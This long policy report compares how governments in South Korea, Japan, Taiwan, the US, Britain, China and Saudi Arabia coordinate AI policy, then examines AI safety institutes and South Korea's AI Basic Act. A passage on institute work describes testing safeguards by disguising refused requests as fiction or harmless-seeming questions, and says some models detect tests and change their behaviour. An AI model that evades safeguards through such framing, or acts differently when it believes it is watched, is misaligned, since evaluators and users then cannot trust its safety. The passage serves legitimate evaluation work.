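Much of this is due to the ministry's plan to spend 3.85 trillion won, nearly a quarter of the entire AI budget, on 10,000 advanced chips of the class of Nvidia's Vera Rubin. By comparison, the average AI project in the 2026 budget cost about 13 billion won. 서 also lists 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of high-quality training data, and 250 billion for AI for All, the free chatbot service. The ministry expects the 250 billion to be enough for ten million users a day.

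The chip purchase fits the master plan's target of 50,000 chips, but the science ministry was already buying chips before the plan existed. Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026) attributes the higher AI spending to the megaprojects, which the government announced in June, and to a set of long-term research projects that followed in August. It doesn't mention the master plan.

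The committee probably had some effect on individual research projects in 2027, but little on total spending. The best example of spending that followed a committee's vote is still the extra money of April 2025. The ministries' joint follow-up paper linked that money to the plan the science minister had written for the earlier committee.

### The search for overlapping projects

At the 14 May meeting, the steering committee decided to extend its planning support beyond research to all other AI spending. It also promised to look closely for similar or overlapping investments across the government.

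The extension could matter a great deal. Money Today puts AI at 4.1 trillion won of the 2027 research budget, the largest share among the government's ten strategic technologies. If that is close to all the AI research the government pays for, about three-quarters of the 16.5 trillion won lies outside research and so outside the science ministry's review. Typical examples are software for tax offices and a chatbot for citizens. But the decision came late for 2027, with 17 days left for ministries to submit their budget requests.

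When the government proposed the 2026 budget, 비즈한국's *Government-led AI Bubble?* reported concerns that several ministries were competing for the same initiatives. The government had also exempted 14 projects from the feasibility study that normally comes before a large investment.

Neither Digital Today's report on the May decision nor the results the committee published later that month mentions a project that the committee cut, merged or moved. The committee may have had successes that were never made public, because a ministry can quietly withdraw a proposal after a conversation. But the 2027 budget contained at least one suspected overlap, and it was the Assembly's budget office that raised it.

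That office described three public AI services as similar: AI for All, an assistant that the interior ministry runs with Naver and Kakao, and a platform for citizens' complaints. It then found that services from a new science ministry unit could also overlap with AI for All. The unit hires developers as civil servants so that the government can build AI services itself. 서 reported in November that the unit had advertised 26 posts and expected to fill seven. Opposition members wanted to cut the unit's entire 2027 operating budget of 6.77 billion won.

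The committee knew about the unit from the beginning. The government presented the plan for the unit to the council of chief AI officers in March, and the unit opened in July, two months after the committee had promised to look for overlaps. Bae was then both the minister responsible for the unit and the committee's acting vice-chair.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the unit. Bae told the November plenary that ministries were running about 30 projects to build AI services from public data, and that the unit would help connect them to AI for All. On that account, the unit does a job that AI for All needs. Kim Jang-kyom, an opposition member of parliament, thought the government should concentrate on coordinating the ministries' projects, which is roughly a control tower's job, instead of building its own.

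On 17 November, parliament's budget subcommittee postponed its decision on the unit. The Rebuilding Korea Party, a smaller party, later complained that postponed items had gone to a group that keeps no transcript, according to 조. If so, the public may never learn the reasons for the final decision.

### A central fund in France and a coordinator without money in the United States

France gives a central office far more control over money. President Emmanuel Macron launched France 2030 in 2021 as a €54 billion programme for new industries and technologies, including AI. The money is in the prime minister's budget, separate from the ministries' budgets, and the General Secretariat for Investment manages it on the prime minister's behalf. Ministries help choose what to support, but the prime minister makes the final decisions, advised by the secretariat. Public bodies such as the investment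 bank Bpifrance run competitions for the funding and pay the winners.

Under this arrangement, a health ministry that wanted the fund to pay for medical AI would have to persuade the secretariat. The secretariat could recommend paying only hospitals that agreed to share their scans, much like the equipment grants that would have strengthened the hypothetical Medical Data Council, but it couldn't change the rules on patient consent. A ministry could also cut its own spending on whatever the fund paid for, leaving the total about the same.

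The American committee of federal agencies has no fund. Under section 9413 of the U.S. Code, it must propose a coordinated AI budget every year to the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that assembles the president's request to Congress. The proposal must aim for a balance of funding sufficient to meet the government's goals for AI. The section doesn't require the budget office to accept the proposal, and Congress makes the final decision on funding.

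The American committee has a fixed place in the budget process. Within 90 days of the president's request, it must also send Congress a report that breaks down AI spending by department for that year and the year before. Outsiders could use it to check whether the health department, for example, had funded what it had agreed to do. The Korean committee's list of 741 projects is a good start toward similar reporting, but would be more useful if it showed which master plan recommendation each project served.

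At the November plenary, the Korean finance minister, Lee Hyoung-il, proposed that bodies which share their data should get extra staff and better treatment in the budget, saying that preparing data for other offices takes repeated work. His proposal goes a little way towards the French model. This kind of compensation held coalitions together in Scharpf and Mohr's simulation, and it might persuade a public hospital to release its scans. The budget ministry, which is separate from Lee's, would have to agree. If it let the committee decide who had shared enough to qualify, the committee would have some control over money for the first time.

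## How do other governments organise the centre?

Japan gives AI policy to its whole cabinet, and Taiwan gives it to a committee of officials and outsiders. The United States has left most AI policy to whichever adviser the president trusts. Britain has a unit in the prime minister's office and is adding a committee of ministers. China works through a commission of the Communist Party. Saudi Arabia has an agency that runs computer systems and can fine companies, and it is the only one of the six that can do much on its own authority.

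### Japan: the cabinet in another form

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, created an AI Strategy Headquarters inside the cabinet. According to the government's outline of the bill, the prime minister leads the headquarters, with the chief cabinet secretary and a minister for AI strategy as deputies and every other minister as a member. Companies and academics have no seats, although the government consults a separate panel of experts.

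The headquarters drafts the national AI plan, pushes ministries to carry it out and coordinates other important AI policies. It can ask ministries, local governments and public corporations for documents, explanations and other help. It can also ask companies if it has a special need. The outline contains no penalty for refusing.

Once the headquarters has drafted the plan, the prime minister must ask the cabinet to adopt it. Although the same ministers sit in both bodies, cabinet approval has a legal effect because, under Japan's Cabinet Act, the prime minister directs the ministries on the basis of policies that the cabinet has decided. Approval therefore gives the prime minister grounds to tell a slow ministry to carry out its part of the plan.

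On 19 December 2025 the headquarters adopted guidelines on the proper development and use of AI. The guidelines encourage businesses and the public to act voluntarily, and they needed only the headquarters' approval. On 23 December the cabinet adopted the plan, which assigns work to ministries.

Japan's minister for AI strategy can also use powers in the law that set up the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister on subjects that cross ministries. The law lets a minister responsible for such a subject recommend that another ministry act, and ask what it did in response. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the minister can ask the prime minister to intervene. The power to recommend resembles the Korean committee's, but the Japanese law also sets out these follow-up steps.

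Japan's centre takes on work with hospital scans that Korea left to a ministry. Japan's draft second plan, from mid-2026, puts the Cabinet Office in charge of infrastructure for sharing data in medicine, education, farming and construction. The health ministry is only one of the "ministries concerned", so a health official who disliked the system's design would have to persuade the Cabinet Office to change it.

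The headquarters has less control over the rules. Under the draft, the prime minister's council on digital and administrative reform would lead a review of laws and guidelines across the government so that organisations can rebuild their work around AI. The AI headquarters would collect information on risks and incidents and encourage ministries to check their own rules voluntarily. If the health ministry checked its consent rules and decided they were fine, the headquarters would again have to rely on persuading it to change them.

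Staffing is also a weakness. The Cabinet Office does the headquarters' paperwork and borrows many of its own officials from other ministries. The draft included a promise to strengthen this secretariat, which suggests that the government found it too small.

The most visible result so far is Gennai, the government's own AI system, which about 180,000 officials can use. The Digital Agency, a different kind of body from the headquarters, leads the project. Ministries had little reason to resist a tool that somebody else would build for them, so we can't tell from Gennai whether the headquarters could make them accept something they disliked.

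The Japanese cabinet by custom decides unanimously, which in theory gives each minister a veto. The prime minister can dismiss a minister who uses it, but rarely wants a public dispute over an issue such as medical data. Officials therefore have good reason to settle disagreements before the cabinet meets, as Scharpf and Mayntz found German officials doing in the 1970s.

The headquarters has already survived one change of prime minister. It began work in September 2025 under Shigeru Ishiba, and Sanae Takaichi, who succeeded him the next month, later adopted the plan. Both belong to the Liberal Democratic Party, so this was an easier test than the changes of ruling party that Korea's two earlier committees did not survive.

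### Taiwan: a mixed committee and a deadline for everyone

Taiwan's AI Basic Act took effect on 14 January 2026, eight days before South Korea's law of the same name. It tells the premier, who leads the government's ministries under the president, to form a National AI Strategy Special Committee. The members come from five groups:

- academics and other experts
- civil society groups and companies that work on AI
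- ministers without portfolio, who have no ministry of their own
- heads of government agencies, or their representatives
- mayors and county magistrates

Taiwan's committee is unusual because it includes mayors and magistrates, who run public hospitals, schools and transport. They are elected, often from a party that opposes the premier's. The premier can give orders to a health minister but has much less power over the mayor of Taipei. A seat on the committee gives the mayor a reason to cooperate and a place to raise objections.

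The committee coordinates, promotes and supervises AI policy, and adopts national guidelines for developing AI. It has to meet only once a year, although the premier must call an extra meeting after an emergency or another major event. A dispute between two ministries over hospital data probably wouldn't trigger an extra meeting, so if it began just after the annual one, somebody would have to settle it elsewhere or wait most of a year.

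The National Science and Technology Council, a ministry-level body that funds research, does the committee's work between meetings. It provides the committee's staff and is the "competent authority", the body responsible for the law as a whole. Like Korea's science ministry, it has its own policies to protect.

The Act gives many practical decisions to bodies other than the strategy committee. Suppose the company with the chest scans wants to sell its finished model in Taiwan. The health ministry decides whether this is a high-risk use, after consulting the Ministry of Digital Affairs. If it is, the product must carry a clear warning. The digital ministry also writes a general scheme for classifying AI risks, which the health ministry follows when it writes detailed rules for medicine. The strategy committee has no formal role in these decisions.

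Taiwan's parliament required every government body to review its laws, regulations and practices against the Act and to fix any conflicts or gaps within two years, by 14 January 2028. Korea's parliament left this to its committee, so a Korean ministry has no comparable duty until the committee recommends a change.

The duty is limited because the Act includes no penalty for missing the date and a ministry can't make parliament pass a bill. A ministry could also conclude that its rules already comply. The health ministry could cite the Act's principles, under which the government must protect privacy and collect no more data than it needs.

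The company would also have an argument, because when rules on AI conflict with other rules, officials should choose the interpretation that favours new technology and services, provided that they respect those same principles. This instruction could influence a dispute sooner than the committee does, because an official can apply it to a single application without waiting for a meeting.

The committee's record is too short to judge. The premier has general authority over the ministries with or without it, so evidence that the committee makes a difference would be a decision the premier would not have taken alone.

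### United States: a lasting committee and a series of advisers

In the United States, Congress has created some central AI bodies by law and presidents have created others themselves. The presidential bodies have had more influence but have not lasted as long as those Congress created, which have little power.

#### The offices that Congress created

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 set up a coordinating office, a committee of federal agencies and an outside advisory committee. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy co-chairs the committee of agencies. The other chair rotates each year among the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

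Under the U.S. Code, an agency joins the committee only if its head and the director of the science office both agree. The health department could therefore avoid a difficult discussion by staying away. Since the committee can only propose a budget, it would have little to offer the department for attending.

The coordinating office supports the two committees, answers enquiries from universities and companies, and helps agencies learn from one another. Some of its staff are on loan from those agencies, and its annual budget request to Congress summarises what each agency has agreed to contribute. Because the office depends on the agencies for people and money, it isn't well placed to overrule them.

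On Metcalfe's scale, this is consultation with some searching for agreement. But under the U.S. Code the whole initiative runs until 1 January 2031, and a president would need Congress to abolish it sooner.

#### The White House AI Council

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which the official govinfo site reproduces, created a much grander body, the White House AI Council. The president's deputy chief of staff for policy chaired it, and the order named 28 other members, including the secretaries of state, defence and health. The chair could invite other agencies to take part, and members could send somebody in their place.

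The council's job was to coordinate the agencies so that they carried out AI policies well and on time. The instructions came from the president. For example, the order required the health secretary to create an AI task force within 90 days, which then had a year to write a plan for the responsible use of AI in health. The secretary also had a year to set up a programme for recording clinical errors that AI causes in hospitals.

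The US president's order is stronger than a Korean policy recommendation because the president commands the departments directly. The order did not command independent regulators, however. It said that the health secretary "shall" act, but that the Federal Communications Commission, an independent regulator, "is encouraged" to consider acting. A closing section preserved the powers Congress had given to departments and the budget office's control over spending proposals.

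The council therefore reminded departments of the president's instructions, and its authority depended on the president's continued interest. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the council less than 15 months after it began. Neither Congress nor the council's 28 members had a vote on the matter.

#### Who coordinates now?

Trump relied on individuals to coordinate AI policy. David Sacks, a technology investor, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency at the start of the term. The job later moved to Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls Wiles the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the White House over eight months, coordinating all the departments involved in AI policy.

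A chief of staff is a very effective coordinator because departments need the president's time and decisions, and the chief of staff largely controls access to both. If the health and commerce departments disagreed about hospital data, Wiles could put the question to the president that afternoon, which no committee in this comparison could do.

Then Wiles left the post and, judging by the headline, nobody had the job. In September 2026 Trump called for an "AI Force", and officials and executives began competing to lead it, as Curi (2026) reported in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*. In both the United States and Korea, the gap arose because the people who did the coordinating left. Korea, however, still had a committee with a vacant post, and a science minister who could fill it temporarily.

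On 3 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as White House AI czar. Clayton leads a new "Super Intelligence Force" that will coordinate the government's dealings with AI, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026). *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the appointment puts an intelligence chief in charge of broad discussions on domestic technology and economic policy.

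The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine what the federal government should be responsible for, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), which quotes the Wall Street Journal. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the end of January 2027. Until then, it's hard to say whether Clayton can settle disputes between departments.

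Clayton has a large staff and legal powers, but they concern the intelligence agencies and wouldn't help in an argument with the health secretary about patient records. The 2020 law barred the AI initiative from directing intelligence work. Six years later, the president put the head of intelligence in charge of the work on AI. This was legal, but it shows how little Congress's design affects where decisions are made.

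### United Kingdom: a minister, a taskforce and a committee

Britain reorganised its centre twice in 2026. In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had led on AI. Most of its work went to a larger business department, while online safety and digital policy went elsewhere. Kanishka Narayan, until then a junior minister, became the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026).

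Three days later Burnham announced an AI Taskforce in the prime minister's own office. It directs and implements the government's AI strategy and leads the adoption of AI in public services. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) describes who is in charge:

- Patrick Vallance, a former science minister, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister.
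- Narayan leads the taskforce.
- The taskforce reports to Narayan and to the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant.

This could work well if the three agree. If they don't, a health official with a complaint can choose whom to take it to, as in Korea.

The government says it took the idea for the AI Taskforce from the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Britain's Covid vaccines in 2020. The comparison is only partly convincing. The Vaccine Taskforce had to obtain one product and had the government's permission to spend billions on it. The AI Taskforce has to change how hospitals, schools and tax offices work, and other ministers are responsible for those services.

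On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that he would chair a new AI Cabinet Committee to pursue the benefits of AI "while managing it safely". The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), does not name any other members, list the committee's powers or give a date for its first meeting.

British cabinet committees rest on convention rather than statute, so they don't need a list of powers. According to the Cabinet Manual, the official guide to how the government works, a committee's decision has the same authority as a decision of the full cabinet. All ministers must then support it in public or resign. This is arbitration, the sixth step on Metcalfe's scale, and Korea's Act has no equivalent.

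The committee could settle the hospital dispute by deciding that the law should change. English law lets the health secretary make regulations, with parliament's approval, that allow others to use confidential patient information for medical purposes without consent. The committee can't make those regulations itself, but if it decides that the health secretary should, the health secretary has to propose and defend them or leave the government.

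The convention works this way when a prime minister enforces it. As of early December 2026 the committee has made no decisions, so nobody can say whether Burnham will use it to settle arguments or mainly to show that he takes the subject seriously.

Burnham's other actions that day suggest he doesn't always need a committee. After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had probably helped, he asked the cabinet secretary to arrange a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Departments tend to dislike outsiders inspecting their weaknesses, but they can't easily refuse the prime minister.

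The events behind the announcement also show an advantage of keeping technical staff close to the leader. The AI Security Institute, Britain's safety institute, moved to the prime minister's office in July. On 29 November it warned Burnham in a letter that AI capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. He quoted the letter to MPs the next day and told them that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The warning would probably have taken longer to reach him through a separate science department.

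Burnham abolished a department, created a taskforce and announced a committee within about four months, and a successor could reverse all of it just as quickly.

The Treasury writes the Budget, and a cabinet committee can argue with its decisions but has no special power to change them. The latest Budget provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

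### China: a Party commission above the ministries

China's highest body for technology policy, the Central Science and Technology Commission, belongs to the Communist Party rather than the state. The Party created it in March 2023 under a plan to reorganise Party and state institutions. State media have identified its head as Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the seven members of the Party's top committee. The Party has not published a full list of the commission's members.

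The commission sets science and technology strategy, chooses major national research tasks and coordinates the state's most important laboratories. It covers other fields besides AI, such as semiconductors and space.

The relationship between China's commission and the ministries is the reverse of the Korean one. Korea's science ministry drafts the master plan and lends the committee the head of its support team, whereas China's reform made the entire Ministry of Science and Technology the commission's working office. The Chinese ministry can still influence what the commission sees, but it does so as the commission's staff.

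The same reform shrank the science ministry's role. The ministry stopped managing individual research projects and lost its work on farming technology to the agriculture ministry, on high-tech industry to the industry ministry, and on recruiting foreign experts to the labour ministry. Few ministries give up so much willingly. The Party's leadership decided on these changes when it created the commission, so they are evidence of the leadership's power, not the commission's.

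A Chinese minister who ignored the commission would be defying the Party, which controls the careers of nearly all senior officials, but would not be breaking any statute. The Party's control over careers is a stronger sanction than anything in the laws of Japan, Taiwan or Korea, though outsiders can rarely see the Party use it.

The commission shares responsibility for China's AI policy with other bodies. In August 2025 the government published its "AI Plus" policy for spreading AI through the economy, and made the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's planning ministry, responsible for coordinating it. The Cyberspace Administration issues most of the rules for AI services and also serves as the office of a separate Party commission on the internet.

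The rules for chatbots and similar services give a rare view of how these bodies deal with one another. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published a strict draft on its own, which would have given companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final rules came out in July without the three-month limit, and six other bodies had signed them, including the planning, science and industry ministries.

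Companies had also complained about the draft, so the ministries may not have been the only reason it changed. But the change looks very much like ordinary bargaining between ministries, and there is no public sign that the science commission settled it. Even with a powerful body at the top, ministries still have to agree on details that the leaders have no time for.

### Saudi Arabia: an agency that runs the systems

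The Saudi Data and AI Authority is a permanent agency with its own staff and budget. A royal order created it in August 2019. It answers to the prime minister, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who has held that office since 2022 and also chairs the agency's board. Its president, Abdullah Alghamdi, runs it day to day.

The authority took over the National Information Center, which had belonged to the interior ministry and holds some of the state's most important databases. It also has an office that sets rules for government data and a centre that develops AI. Ministries therefore need the authority in a way that no Korean ministry needs the National AI Strategy Committee. To connect their services to the national databases, they must meet the authority's technical requirements.

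The authority's Tawakkalna app shows what this makes possible. The authority launched it in May 2020 to issue permits for leaving home during the Covid curfew, and later added each person's vaccination status. In August 2021, people began having to show that they were vaccinated to enter shops, workplaces and public buildings. The interior ministry announced this requirement, and the app made it workable for millions of people.

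A committee could have recommended such an app and then waited for several ministries to agree on who would build it. The authority already had the engineers and much of the data, but it still relied on another ministry to tell the public what to do.

The authority is also a regulator. It enforces the country's personal data law, which became fully enforceable in September 2024. Companies that break the law can face fines of up to 5 million riyals (about 1.3 million US dollars), or double that for a repeat offence. None of the central committees elsewhere can fine companies.

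Combining these jobs creates a conflict of interest. If the Saudi authority wanted hospital scans for a national medical model, it could build the platform, help write the rules for using it and then judge whether the use of patients' data was lawful. In Korea, the science ministry would have to satisfy a separate privacy commission, which is slower but gives patients less reason to worry.

It also isn't clear who would win if the health ministry refused to hand over the scans. The authority controls databases and standards, but the health ministry is responsible for the hospitals. The crown prince could decide between them, but the authority would then be a party to the dispute rather than its arbitrator.

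### Seven governments and five tests

The table applies the five tests to each country's main central body. The rows for China and Saudi Arabia are accurate as of 2025.

| Body | Legal force | Control of money | Staff of its own | Recorded win over an objector | Survives a new leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: National AI Strategy Committee | Weak pass: a ministry must plan a response | No: it advises | Weak: relies on loans from ministries | None known | Now in statute; two earlier committees closed |
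| Japan: AI Strategy Headquarters | Pass, once the cabinet adopts its plan | No | Weak: uses the Cabinet Office | None known | Yes, within one party |
| Taiwan: Strategy Special Committee | Weak: the premier's authority does the work | No | No: uses the science council | Too new | In statute; untested |
| United States: Clayton's group | None beyond the president's | No | Unclear | Too new | Unlikely: the 2023 council didn't |
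| United Kingdom: AI Cabinet Committee | Pass, by convention and not by law | No: the Treasury decides | Probably the AI Taskforce | Too new | Easy to abolish |
| China: Science and Technology Commission | Pass, through Party discipline | Partly: it chooses major projects | Yes: a whole ministry | None public | Untested |
| Saudi Arabia: Data and AI Authority | Pass over data and companies | Its own budget only | Yes | None known against a ministry | Untested |

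None of the seven bodies has a clear pass in the fourth column of tests. Three are less than a year old, and China's works in secret. But Japan's headquarters and Korea's committee have both worked openly for more than a year, and neither has produced a case.

Committees that rest on convention are stronger than they look in the first column. The British committee has no statute behind it, but it may well bind ministers more tightly than the Korean one, which is backed by several articles of law. A statute helps a committee survive, but ministers are more likely to obey it if they lose their jobs for refusing.

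No committee in the table controls a budget. Governments seem much more willing to let a central AI body choose priorities than to let it fund them.

### What changes with the form

The hospital dispute would go differently in front of each kind of body.

Members of a committee made up only of ministers have the authority to act on what they agree. The health minister can change the rules or propose a new law, and can promise to do so during the meeting, which makes a minister's agreement more valuable than anyone else's. But ministers have little time to study questions as detailed as the use of pseudonymised scans, and will mostly read what their own officials have written. They also have to work together on everything else, so the industry minister may let the health minister win this argument in return for support on another one. The company with the medical model would never learn that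 this was why it lost.

Adding civilians brings in people who have tried to train such a model and know which rule stopped them. Health officials would find it harder to tell them that the existing system works well. Patients' groups could also gain a voice, if the leader appoints any. The drawback is that most of the people who decide don't have to carry out the decisions. They can recommend an ambitious change and return to their universities and companies, leaving the health ministry to deal with the difficulties. Their employers may also profit from what they recommend.

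An adviser in the leader's office is the quickest way to coordinate departments. One phone call to the health department may be enough if the department believes the adviser speaks for the president. The adviser can also take up a problem that no committee has on its agenda. But this arrangement depends entirely on the adviser's relationship with the leader, and the calls leave few public records. When Wiles left, the departments lost the person who knew what each of them had promised.

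A standing agency offers the most practical benefits. It could build a secure place for researchers to use the scans, which might satisfy the health ministry better than any vote. It also keeps its engineers when a minister resigns, and can learn from its mistakes. But it develops its own interests. Once it runs a data platform, it will want more data, and the health ministry will treat it as a rival, so somebody above both still has to decide between them.

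Most governments combine these forms. Korea has a mixed committee and a presidential adviser, Japan has a committee of ministers and a Digital Agency, and Britain will soon have a committee of ministers alongside a staff unit. A combination makes sense if one body decides and another does the work. Japan comes closest to this, with ministers adopting the plan and the Digital Agency running Gennai. Britain could too, if Burnham's committee settles disputes between ministers and leaves the taskforce to help departments carry out its decisions.

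## What can an AI safety institute order anyone to do?

The AI safety institutes of South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan can't order a company or a ministry to do anything. They test AI models, publish methods for testing and advise their governments. When they find something alarming, they have to persuade somebody else to act. The European Union's AI Office has much more power, because it can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission, which it is part of, can fine them.

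### What the staff do all day

AI safety institutes mostly test models. At South Korea's institute, six technical evaluators check whether advanced models could be used for a cyberattack, give out dangerous biological information, or let users bypass the developer's safeguards, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*.

To test a model's safeguards, evaluators might write 100 requests that it ought to refuse and send each one as it stands. They then disguise the same requests, for instance as scenes in a novel or as a series of harmless-looking questions. If the model refuses 98 of the plain requests but only 60 of the disguised ones, its safeguards depend too much on wording. A specialist then has to read the answers the model should have refused to give, because a recipe for a toxin is much less worrying if it doesn't work. The evaluators repeat all this several times,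 since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

Recent models can also detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. A good result may then show only that the model recognised the test. Evaluators have to make their tests look like ordinary use, which takes longer.

Testing needs computers as well as people. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes, so the evaluators would need two servers just to load the model. South Korea's institute has five servers, two of them rented from a private cloud company. The office of Lee Jeong-heon, a member of parliament from the governing party, thinks five servers are too few to test the largest models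 properly.

The institute needs its own servers only to test models that anyone can download, which developers can't take back after a bad result. If a model stays on its developer's computers, evaluators can send it questions over the internet.

Institutes turn some of what they learn into tools and guidance. Britain's institute released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, in May 2024. In September 2024, Japan's institute published guides to safety evaluation and to red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In March 2026, Korea's institute published a Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI (Korea AI Safety Institute, *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개*, 2026). A newer English edition was already out, so the institute promised to translate that one too.

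The rest of an institute's job is advising government. According to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page, its policy section is responsible for responding to AI risks in national security and working with institutes abroad. Britain's institute did similar work in November 2026, when it wrote to Burnham about how quickly AI was advancing.

### The design of 2024 and what has changed

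Britain announced a taskforce in April 2023 to study the most advanced models. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first such body, in November 2023, when it held a summit on AI safety. The United States announced its own institute that month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

All three institutes fit Araujo and colleagues' description of technical government bodies without regulatory powers. They worked on research, standards and cooperation. In Japan and the United States, the standards were procedures that companies could ignore.

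Two of the institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus further towards crime and national security, and away from subjects such as bias. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both bodies still test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

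The institutes have also grown. The American one had around a dozen staff in 2024. By September 2026 it had 34 and planned to have 80.

AI safety institutes have done well on one of the five tests of authority, surviving a change of leader. Britain's has worked under three prime ministers from two parties. The American one outlasted Joe Biden's presidency, unlike the White House AI Council. South Korea's opened a few weeks before parliament impeached Yoon Suk-yeol and continued under Lee Jae-myung. This may be because an institute without powers doesn't threaten any ministry, and any government can use its findings.

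### Four institutes compared

| Institute | Legal basis | Host | 2026 budget, billion won | Staff, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | 8.9 | 7 in the evaluation office |
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | Government decision | Prime minister's office | About 122 | About 200 |
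| United States: CAISI | Commerce Department decision | National Institute of Standards and Technology | About 23 | 34 |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Government decision | Information-technology Promotion Agency | More than 80 | 31 |

Lee Jeong-heon's office supplied the budget figures and most of the staff figures, and it got the Korean figures from the science ministry and the institute. The staff figures aren't quite comparable, because the seven Korean staff, one of whom works on law and norms, are only the evaluation office, while the 200 British staff are the whole institute. But more than 100 of the British staff are technical, so the gap is still wide. Britain's institute also has priority access to national computing facilities worth £1.5 billion.

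Japan's AI safety institute is funded with money that the government added to the national budget during the year. Japan plans to increase the institute's staff to 60 in 2026 and eventually to about 200.

South Korea's institute is the only one of the four with its own article in a national AI law, but it has the smallest budget. This may be partly because it is an affiliate of ETRI, a state-funded research institute. In 2024 the government expected the institute to start with ten people from ETRI and other bodies and to hire about 20 more after 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. Only eight ETRI staff had arrived when it opened, and there were already complaints of a staff shortage.

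Lee Jeong-heon blames this structure and wants parliament to amend the AI Basic Act so that the institute controls its own budget and hiring. A director can't compete for well-known researchers if someone else sets their salaries. But Japan's institute is also part of another public agency and is growing quickly, so a host agency doesn't have to keep an institute small if the government wants it to grow.

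None of the four institutes can require a developer to provide a model. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to important new models before and after release. South Korea's institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 17 June 2026, which extended OpenAI's October 2025 partnership with the science ministry to cover safety (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*). Such memorandums rarely create legally enforceable duties.

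An evaluator given two days with a finished chatbot will learn less than one given a month with a version that has its safeguards switched off. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can refuse the longer test or let the agreement lapse after an unwelcome result.

An institute doesn't need a company's cooperation to test a model that anyone can download. In July 2026 CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could help with cyberattacks, whether it posed biological risks and whether its safeguards could be bypassed. Z.ai has released many of its models for anyone to download.

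### Research for the institute, powers for the minister

Under the AI Basic Act as parliament first passed it, the science minister "may" operate a safety institute. According to ITIF, the institute's tasks under Article 12 are analysing risks, developing standards and technology for evaluating safety, and cooperating with other countries. None of these tasks requires companies to do anything.

South Korea's AI safety institute can carry out assessments and help others with theirs, but a company doesn't need its approval to release a model. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation* quotes its first director, Kim Myung-joo, as saying "We Are Not a Regulatory Agency" in an interview around the opening. Press accounts can make the institute sound more powerful. For example, Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*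 says it will "oversee" assessments of safety and trust.

Articles 32, 40 and 43 contain the binding rules, and the science minister enforces them.

Under Article 32, operators of the largest systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. The operators do the testing themselves and don't have to hand a model to the safety institute first.

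The draft decree of September 2025 applied these duties to systems at or above $10^{26}$ calculations. Lee describes this as a number of calculations per second, but the threshold concerns the total used to train a system. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each performing $10^{15}$ calculations a second without a break. The training run would reach the threshold after

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{4}\times 10^{15}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

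which a large AI company can manage. A threshold of $10^{26}$ calculations per second would take a hundred billion such chips, and the article would apply to nobody.

ITIF wants to drop the threshold because the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger. A small model trained on data about viruses could be more dangerous than a huge one trained on novels. ITIF would instead have the institute test systems already in use in sensitive fields, track failures and publish what it finds. This would be a much more useful job than the one Article 12 gives the institute, but the institute would still have no power to make a company fix the failures.

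Article 40 lets the ministry investigate a company it suspects of breaking the rules on labelling, the safety of the largest systems or high-impact AI (AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights). Officials can visit the company, examine its records and demand data before the minister decides whether to issue a corrective order, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*.

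Under Article 43, a company can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000) without a prior order for some simple failures, such as not telling users in advance that a service uses AI. For other breaches, the minister must first issue an order. Shin & Kim draw this distinction even within the labelling rules, where a missing label leads to a corrective order but a missing advance notice leads to a fine. A company that neglected the safety duties in Article 32 would also get an order first, and would risk a fine only if it disobeyed.

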